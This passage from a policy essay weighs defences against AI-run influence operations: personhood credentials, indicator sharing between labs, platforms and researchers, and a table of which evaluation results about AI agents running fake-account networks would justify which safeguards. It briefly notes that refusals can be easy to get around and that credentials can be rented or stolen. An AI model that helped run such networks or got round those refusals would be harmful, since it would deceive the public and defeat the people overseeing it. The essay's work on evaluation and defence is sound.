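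How well credentials would work against organized operators is largely unknown. A credential can show that a person exists, but not that the person writes the posts, so an operator could rent or steal credentials. Running a network would still cost more if a ban applied to the credential as well as the account. The 1,000-account network would go through about 1,100 credentials a month, which would cost $22,000 at an invented rental price of $20 each.

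The same rule would make mistakes much more serious. A person wrongly banned couldn't open another account and could lose access to every platform that honored the ban. Given the error rates of today's detectors, permanent bans on credentials would be hard to justify.

Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger identity signals one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they warn that proof of personhood is not a complete solution. Millions of people online have no identification, and collecting biometric data creates privacy risks. A voluntary scheme would do less harm. For example, a neighborhood group could admit only verified people while the rest of the platform stayed open. Over time, though, users might distrust anyone without a credential.

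### Sharing indicators

Labs, platforms and researchers each see part of a network. If one of them shares indicators, such as domains, account names or hosting details, the others can search for the rest of the network. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation this way, after a tip from OpenAI. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) also describes the company sharing intelligence with authorities and other companies.

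Outside researchers can find things a platform doesn't know. Six days after Twitter released its data on the networks that targeted the 2022 midterms, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published an analysis. DiResta recalls that they had also found activity by a few Iranian accounts on Reddit, which Twitter might not have been able to see from its own records.

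Indicators are most useful when a network's accounts share a weakness, such as the Russian bot farm's two email domains. They will be less useful against agents that use separate infrastructure for each account. If one company wrongly flags an account and shares that indicator, the account may come under suspicion everywhere, so someone needs to check each tip. In 2020 the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent 15 relevant tips to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group that DiResta helped run. The group considered nine worth passing to platforms, which ignored some of what it sent. DiResta is defending her own work, but her account suggests that both the researchers and the platforms used judgment.

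Political support may be the weakest point. Critics called this work censorship, and much of it has since stopped. Schroeder and colleagues propose a network of universities, civil society groups and international bodies that would collect narrowly defined data, protect privacy and let approved researchers examine the data. Spreading the work among many organizations might make it harder for any one government to shut down or control.

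### What each test result would justify

Developers don't need to run the expensive whole-chain test on every model. Meta's hacking evaluations begin with simple challenges. If a model has at least a 75% chance of solving them within ten attempts in any category, Meta treats it as high risk until harder tests are complete. A simulated campaign like Anthropic's could be the first stage of testing for influence operations, and developers could reserve the test on real defenses and people for models that score well.

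The safeguards should then match the test results. The more a safeguard burdens people who have done nothing wrong, the stronger the result needed to justify it.

| Result | What it would justify | What it would not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do no better than a simple script | Better platform defenses against all automation | Restrictions on the model |
| Agents fail alone, but a human team does much better with the model than without it | Refusals, monitoring at the lab and shared indicators | Special rules for autonomous agents |
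| Agents succeed only with purchased accounts | Re-verification of old accounts and action against sellers | Harder puzzles for everyone at sign-up |
| Agents keep a network running, but hardly anyone responds | Limits on agents' tools, closer monitoring and another test | Compulsory proof of personhood |
| Agents run a network and groups accept them, but the released model reliably refuses | A hosted release with monitoring and tool limits, and no open-weight release | Withholding the hosted model |
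| Agents run a network, groups accept them and the refusals are easy to get around | Delaying the hosted release until the safeguards improve | Relying on bans after the harm is done |
| Existing open-weight models do just as well | Stronger platform checks, voluntary proof of personhood and more sharing | Withholding a new model that adds nothing |

More than one row can apply. If agents could run a network but a human team with the same model did even better, both the second row and one of the later rows would apply. The last row also takes priority over the fifth row's ban on open-weight release, because keeping a model's weights private protects nobody if operators already have an equally good model. A lab would still have to monitor its own customers.

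The results would need an expiry date, because a new model, a cheaper one or a change in a platform's defenses could move an agent to a different row of the table within months. Companies should also commit to the table's right-hand column, since rules about fake accounts can easily stay in place after the evidence no longer supports them, and much of the burden would fall on people who post anonymously.

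Some results will be inconclusive, as Anthropic's was for Claude Mythos 5.1. For other dangers, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. The same rule would be sensible for influence operations. A developer whose model scored like Mythos 5.1 would immediately add monitoring and tool limits, and would keep the model's parameters private until a harder test settled the question.
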